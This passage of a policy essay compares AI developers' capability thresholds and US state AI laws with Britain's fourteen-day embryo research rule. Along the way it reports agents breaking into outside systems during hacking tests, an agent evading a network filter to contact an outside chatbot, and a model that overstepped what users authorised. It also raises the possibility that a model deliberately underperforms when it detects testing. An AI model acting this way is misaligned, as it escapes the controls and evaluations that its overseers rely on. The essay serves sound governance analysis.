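*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats changes of this sort as a reason for alarm. It lists commitments that a cautious person might have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if an AI system deceived people or pretended to share their aims. It argues that models have since done, or nearly done, everything on the list, so companies should pause as if they had made those promises.

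This is a useful check against limits that move whenever a model approaches them. But it assumes that people in 2020 would have chosen the right lines, and Anthropic's explanation is that it had not done so. A developer will move a limit when it learns that a capability is less dangerous than it feared, but also when it has merely grown used to the capability. It is not easy to tell from the published reasons which has happened.

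### Anthropic's test for AI-driven research

If AI systems could do most of the work of improving AI, progress might become too fast for developers to test what they were building. Anthropic added a threshold for this capability in October 2024 and has since changed its definition several times.

| Date | What would meet the threshold |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Lower level: a model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Higher level: a model can dramatically accelerate AI progress |
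| February 2026 | A model could compress two years of progress, at the rate of 2018 to 2024, into one |
| April 2026 | The same, but Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers |
| July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or progress has doubled, plausibly because of AI, and seems likely to accelerate further |

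The lower level set in March 2025 was the most concrete of these, since most people can picture an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach that level. The company added that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence, and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

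Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the entry-level test. It dealt with sabotage under a separate threshold, which depends on how heavily people rely on an AI system and what the system can access. The change left no published test of whether a model can do a junior researcher's job.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains what doubling the rate of progress means. If developers use three times as much computing power in an ordinary year and their methods become three times as efficient, the combined improvement is ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). This is far more demanding than doubling each researcher's output, because twice as much work does not necessarily produce twice as much progress.

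The July revision also settled how to treat progress that AI sustains but does not speed up. For example, if chips became scarce, human researchers alone might manage only a threefold improvement in a year, but still achieve the usual ninefold with AI tools. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress, since a ninefold improvement equals two successive threefold ones, but the overall rate would be no higher than before. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the second test, arguing that the trend might continue if other factors kept slowing progress as fast as AI sped it up.

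That is a coherent definition of the runaway process Anthropic wants to detect. It also means that AI could do a large share of the research without triggering the threshold if total progress stayed on trend. Applying the definition requires estimating how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. The company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

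Anthropic itself judges whether a model has reached this threshold. The company's remaining pledge to delay its work applies only to "highly capable" models, which the threshold is meant to identify. The main requirement for outside review of its risk reports also applies only when a report covers such a model and leaves out important information, so an outsider who suspected that Anthropic had failed to recognize that a model had reached the threshold could not use that requirement to check.

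As a partial remedy, Anthropic has since April 2026 allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from management, to request an outside review. The Trust must approve the reviewers. Anthropic is not known to have declared that any model has reached the threshold.

### Why developers stopped work in 2026

Developers held back models several times in 2026, which is evidence that they will sometimes accept a delay. The Astra delay in August is the clearest case of a delay caused by a threshold set in advance. Most of the other delays followed an incident.

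In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI then paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August. No capability threshold required the two-week pause, although OpenAI's growing concern about Astra probably made it more cautious about restarting.

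Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it announced that it had halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The company had dropped its general pledge to pause six months earlier. When it revised the policy in April, it stressed that it remained free to stop work whenever it thought this appropriate.

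Another OpenAI pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces it to 20 September, when an agent in training evaded a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. In both accounts, OpenAI was reacting to something its agents had already done.

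The last case fits neither category. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI abandoned a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within what its users had authorised. Testing revealed the problem before any public release. But the problem was the model's behaviour, and the report mentions no capability threshold.

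Incidents may have more effect because they leave less to interpret. A break-in has a victim and a date, and outsiders can investigate it, whereas a threshold usually applies only if a developer concludes from its own tests that its model is too dangerous. The written policies could still have helped indirectly. Anthropic's 2025 version required the company to prepare and rehearse procedures for pausing training, and OpenAI would have had less reason to look for Critical abilities in Astra if it had never defined them.

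## What does the fourteen-day rule teach about AI red lines?

Several writers and politicians have offered Britain's rules on embryo research as a model for AI. The licensing system is a better model than the fourteen-day limit, because an AI system's abilities are harder to measure than an embryo's age. American legislators have so far copied neither the licensing nor the limit. California and New York require large AI developers to publish a safety plan, but neither state sets a level of ability at which a developer must stop.

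### Warnock as a model

Verity Harding makes the fullest argument for the comparison in *AI Needs You* (2024). Harding advised Nick Clegg when he was Britain's deputy prime minister and later ran global policy at Google DeepMind. She looks for guidance on AI in the history of the space race, IVF and the internet, and finds the closest match in IVF. In a passage quoted in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review of her book and two others, she says that people then also feared corporate influence and worried "about what it means to be a human".

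In Harding's account, Britain set boundaries carefully, looked for consensus and then let research go ahead within those boundaries. The Morning Star's review of the book adds that the settlement stopped IVF from being a political target in Britain, as it still is in the United States. Harding concludes that democracies can shape AI too, as long as citizens take part. She told TIME that AI is "too important just to be left to the AI community alone".

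The British record supports her claim about the outcome more than her claim about consensus, because Warnock's committee was divided and supporters of research needed six years to win over Parliament.

Baroness Harding (2026), a Conservative peer, made a similar case in January 2026 in *AI Systems*, when she asked the government to consider a Warnock-style inquiry into artificial general intelligence. She argued that Britain's AI Security Institute finds out what models do, but that ethicists, philosophers and social scientists should help decide what models ought to do. She also told the Lords that embryos in Warnock's time survived "only for a couple of days". Robert Edwards had reported survival to nine days, so her account makes the limit look further ahead of the science than it was.

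Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* records another exchange in the Lords, in which a member asked for a commission like Warnock's. The minister made no promises and replied that the Institute already studied the implications of AI for society.

A commission could settle less about AI than Warnock's committee settled about embryos. The committee faced a moral disagreement that no experiment could resolve, about a limit that was easy to measure. Hardly anyone defends letting AI systems attack hospitals or help build biological weapons, but people disagree about how likely these harms are, how to test for them and how much delay to accept to prevent them. Philosophers and lay members could help decide how much delay to accept and how much control people should hand to machines, but they could not say whether a test of hacking ability works.

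*Silicon Sovereigns* objects that fertility treatment had an unusually clear goal, to let infertile people have a child, which made it easier to debate and draw red lines beyond it. AI has no single goal. The essay suggests that limits on weapons of mass destruction would have been a better example of control. Canon Mike Williams, in *Book Review*, doubts that one country's experience suits a global industry, and worries about how long Britain took. The political theorist Jude Browne (2025), in *Repro-tech and the Genetic Supermarket*, sees some promise in Warnock's approach as a wider model for governing technology, but contrasts it with what she regards as a general decline in regulation.

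### Where the comparison breaks down

An AI model's abilities are harder to agree on than an embryo's age, which inspectors can read from laboratory records. Two groups testing the same model may disagree about its abilities because the result depends on the tasks they choose, the tools they give it and how many attempts they allow. The disagreement over self-replication arose in this way.

The nearest AI equivalent to counting days is counting the operations used to train a model. The California and New York laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later training. A model built with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and refined with another 3 × 10²⁵ is covered, because the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. Developers can calculate this total from their own records. But a more efficient training method could produce the same dangerous ability with fewer operations. Neither state forbids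 developers to exceed the threshold, which only helps determine who has to file reports.

The timescale is a larger difference. Thirty-two years passed between the Warnock Report and the experiments of 2016. OpenAI declared a model Critical for hacking less than three years after first defining that level, and Anthropic withdrew its general pledge to pause after about two and a half years. Britain took nine years just to make its law, from the committee's first work in July 1982 to August 1991. On that timetable, a limit proposed by a committee appointed in September 2023, when Anthropic published its first policy, would take effect in late 2032. Parliament could argue for so long partly because no laboratory grew an embryo to the primitive streak in the meantime.

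British embryologists also need a licence before they begin and can go to prison for keeping an embryo too long, whereas most AI limits are promises that a company writes, interprets and amends. Britain had an advantage in regulating embryo research because some of the leading laboratories were in the country. Speaking for the government in *AI Systems*, Lord Leong (2026) accepted that American companies are the main providers of the most advanced AI. A British law could keep their models out of Britain but could hardly stop the companies from building them.

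Countries compete in embryo research too. Danielle Hamm, director of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, warned that Britain risks "falling behind" in fertility research if its rules do not keep up, according to BioNews' *NCOB director calls for modernisation of embryo and fertility research regulations*. A country that falls behind in embryology loses some prestige, investment and perhaps treatments, whereas governments fear that falling behind in AI would also weaken their armed forces. *Silicon Sovereigns* reports that, outside the European Union, fear of losing a competitive advantage has made states wary of new AI laws. It adds that by 2022 companies were releasing all but three of the dozens of significant new models in one index. A public funder such as the Medical Research Council could influence embryologists through its grants, but the companies releasing these models do not depend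 on grants.

The last difference is who gets hurt. Growing an embryo to day fifteen may wrong the embryo, but it harms nobody outside the laboratory. An AI system that breaks into a hospital's computers can injure strangers, and thieves who copy a dangerous model can keep using it after its developer withdraws it. So an AI limit has to work before the first serious breach, while the embryo rule could survive one. But people who might become victims have a selfish reason to defend an AI limit, and their support could help it last. The fourteen-day rule never had supporters of that kind.

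### What the law requires in 2026 and 2027

New York came close to banning the release of dangerous models. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the lawyer Michael Atleson calls duties like this "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe risks.

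New York removed the ban before it could take effect. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that Hochul had made her signature conditional on amendments, and that the version she signed on 27 March 2026 no longer included the prohibition. That version also dropped a yearly independent audit and cut the largest fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Even the original ban limited risk rather than ability, so somebody would have had to judge which risks were unreasonable.

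The amended version largely follows California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has been in force since 1 January 2026 and is reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how it defines thresholds for catastrophic risk and what it does when a model may have reached one. It must also "comply with" that framework, so a limit the company adopts voluntarily is legally binding for as long as it stays in the framework.

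But the company chooses the threshold and can change it. It has to publish the new version and a justification within thirty days of a material change. The Act sets no waiting period, so a developer could apparently loosen a threshold, release a model the next day and publish the justification four weeks later. If embryo research worked this way, each laboratory would set its own limit in days and publish its reasons when it raised the limit. The largest fine, according to Cooley, is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to need a framework.

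New York has added a requirement that looks more like a licence. Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, so a developer can comply without showing that its model is safe. The office that receives these statements can write further rules, including on reporting. It could become more like the embryo regulator if legislators gave it the power to refuse developers permission.

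The European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of AI and requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it does not set a level of ability at which they must stop. Britain has no comparable law. Leong said that most AI should be regulated where people use it and doubted that one bill could cover everything. In July 2026 the government was preparing a "regulation for growth Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

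Unlike the fourteen-day rule, none of these laws sets a specific limit, in this case a level of capability, that a developer may not pass. The American state laws may not last in their present form, since the White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws.

### Six ways to make a limit stronger

The embryo rule, the older technologies and the AI policies suggest six features that could help an AI limit last. Each feature also has a case that counts against it.

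| Feature | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger that can be counted | An auditor can check a fourteen-day limit from a laboratory's records | Some embryos spent fourteen days in a dish without developing that far |
| An outside assessor | OpenAI decided both when Astra was Critical and when its safeguards were good enough | Outside testers reached different conclusions about self-replication |
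| Amendment only by a legislature | The British limit has outlasted the stem cell society's prohibition | New York removed its ban on risky releases before it took effect |
| A review before crossing becomes feasible | Governments rewrote the seabed rules before commercial mining, and Britain and Germany then joined | The balloon ban came up for renewal as airships began to work, and most great powers stayed out |
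| Recorded reasons | The Warnock Report shows which safeguard a twenty-eight-day limit would give up | Anthropic published its reasons for dropping its pledge, and dropped it anyway |
| Wording that covers substitutes | Gas cylinders escaped a ban on gas projectiles | The balloon ban covered similar new methods and still failed |

The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* combines a count of days with a judgement about the embryo's development by presuming that the primitive streak has appeared by the end of fourteen days. An AI law could similarly presume that any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power has a dangerous ability until an independent test shows otherwise. An unclear result, like those Anthropic described in 2026, would then leave the limit in place. The presumption would not cover a small, efficient model trained with less computing power than that.

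In *New rules?*, Smakman and Davies (2024) drew lessons for AI from how Britain regulates medicines, finance and carbon emissions. They concluded that regulators and independent bodies should lead the development of tests, because companies that design their own have a conflict of interest and may game them. They also wanted Parliament to give new powers and a statutory basis to AI regulators and the bodies that support them, including what is now the AI Security Institute. Leong says the Institute has tested more than thirty advanced models, but describes it as working closely with developers. An embryo inspector is in a stronger position because the regulator can withhold a licence.

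Giving control to a legislature makes a limit harder to weaken, but also harder to correct. According to PoliticsHome, the British embryo regulator has been waiting for a formal response to proposals it made in 2023. An AI test could become useless in that time. To deal with this, legislators could let the regulator tighten a limit but keep the power to loosen it themselves. The risk is that a cautious regulator would keep tightening the limit, because it would be blamed for accidents but not for discoveries that the limit prevented.

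The balloon ban shows the risk of end dates more than of reviews, because it lapsed unless governments renewed it. California handles its definitions more safely. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update them, taking into account whether outsiders can verify who is covered. If legislators ignore the advice, the old definitions stay in force.

The original New York law covered one kind of substitute, models made by distillation, in which developers train a new model on the output of a more powerful one. The amended version dropped this wording. That leaves a possible gap, because a distilled model might inherit much of the larger model's ability while its own training stays below 10²⁶ operations. Embryo models have left a similar gap, which the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *How can we regulate embryo model research without stifling it* calls a "regulatory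 lacuna". Broader wording is hard to time. PET published a warning that legislators could start treating embryo models as embryos too late to prevent unethical research, or too early to allow useful work.

Recording the reasons for a limit can make a bad change easier to recognise, though it cannot prevent one. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics attributes the 1990 Act's success and longevity to the ethical foundations in the Warnock Report. Anthropic explained what its thresholds were for, which made it much easier for outsiders to judge whether a new definition served the same purpose.

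### Rewriting a red line on cyberattack

The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 wanted no AI system to carry out serious cyberattacks. Lord Clement-Jones, who has signed the AI Red Lines initiative, told the Lords that in September 2025 Anthropic detected the first documented large-scale espionage campaign to use AI agents (*AI Systems*, 2026). Nobody has the job of deciding whether that campaign crossed the Beijing line, which depends on what counts as serious and on how much of the attack the AI has to do.

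A usable rule would have to settle these points in advance. The version below combines features of the embryo law and the state AI laws, and its numbers are invented.

| Part of the rule | Wording |
|---|---|
| Scope | Any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any model distilled from one |
| Trigger | With its safeguards off and no human help after the first instruction, the model takes control of at least two of twenty secret test networks, with one attempt at each |
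| Presumption | A model within the scope counts as over the limit until the assessor has tested it |
| Assessor | A public body that designs the test, keeps it secret and licenses developers |
| Consequence | No release, and no use outside isolated computers, until the assessor finds that the safeguards prevent such attacks |
| Penalty | Breaking the rule is a crime |
| Amendment | Only the legislature can loosen the rule. The assessor can tighten it, must publish its reasons and reviews it every year |

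This is much closer to the fourteen-day rule, since a developer would know who decides and what follows. But whether a model reaches the trigger depends partly on chance. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of breaking into each test network, independently of the others. The probability that it breaks into none of the twenty is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, and the probability that it breaks into exactly one is 20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 27 per cent. It would therefore stay below the trigger about 39 per cent of the time. If the developer could retest slightly different versions until one passed, the chance of a pass within three independent tries would be about 77 per cent.

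A model that breaks into one network in twenty would stay below the trigger 74 per cent of the time. Yet a criminal who aimed it at 100 similar networks could expect to get into five. Lowering the trigger to one network would catch this model more often, but it would also stop many weaker models. Adding test networks would reduce the error but make the test slower and more expensive. Embryologists do not face this problem, because an embryo's measured age does not depend on chance in this way.

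The test could also understate what a model can do. A developer might not try hard to bring out the model's abilities, or a criminal might later give it better tools than the assessor had. A model might also perform badly on purpose if it could tell it was being tested. The trigger covers only unaided attacks, so a model that needs a person to approve each step could stay under the limit and still make that person a far more dangerous hacker.

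The trigger's meaning would drift even if its wording stayed the same. As companies repaired their networks, the assessor would have to replace the twenty in the test, and a harder set would allow more capable models. The assessor would thereby loosen the limit without asking the legislature. Keeping the old networks would avoid this, but the test would gradually become less like the systems people use.

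Testing an AI model is dangerous in a way that counting an embryo's days is not. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a hacking test, so an assessor who switched off a model's safeguards would need to isolate it very well. Even with a perfect test, the rule would not bind developers in countries that had not adopted it, and defenders who wanted to use the same model to find flaws in their own software would press for exemptions. Legislators might give way before the rule had stopped anyone, as New York's did with a much vaguer ban.

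### The case for adjustable rules

These difficulties support the case for managing AI risks as they appear rather than fixing limits early. Leong warned that without a shared scientific understanding of AI, governments could underreact to threats or overcorrect and hold back innovation. Smakman and Davies say detailed rules are hard to write because an AI system can behave differently in a new setting, change after an update, or serve a purpose nobody foresaw. They call for monitoring after release as well as testing before it.

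A fixed line can also draw attention away from more important dangers. A company that devotes its best staff to measuring self-replication may have fewer people watching how its agents behave on ordinary tasks. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of behaviour found in internal safety tests that were apparently not tied to any threshold, and a rigid rule might have missed it.

This is a strong argument against relying on fixed limits alone, but it depends on who adjusts the limits, and so far AI companies have mostly adjusted their own. Smakman and Davies, who favour flexibility, also conclude that voluntary industry measures are no substitute for a regulator with real enforcement powers. They point out that Britain's existing systems developed over time, and think Parliament could set up AI regulators before all the evidence is available and improve them later.

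Britain has always regulated embryo research through both licensing and a fixed limit. The regulator judges each project and can ask for changes, while Parliament sets the outer limit. *Bright-Line Policy and the Future of the Fourteen-Day Rule* attributes the limit's success to its clarity, stability and public trust. But before 2016, in practice most of the restrictions on research came from licensing. The contents of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Human stem cell-based embryo models* suggest a similar plan for research on these models, with firm red lines alongside regulation that develops in three stages.

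A fixed outer limit on AI makes most sense when people can identify a violation without measuring the system's abilities, as with a ban on letting machines launch nuclear weapons. Limits on hacking or automated research depend on tests that will keep changing, so they need a regulator who can change the tests and refuse permission to release a model. Warnock's committee proposed a licensing body along with the fourteen-day limit, but AI developers still have no equivalent body.
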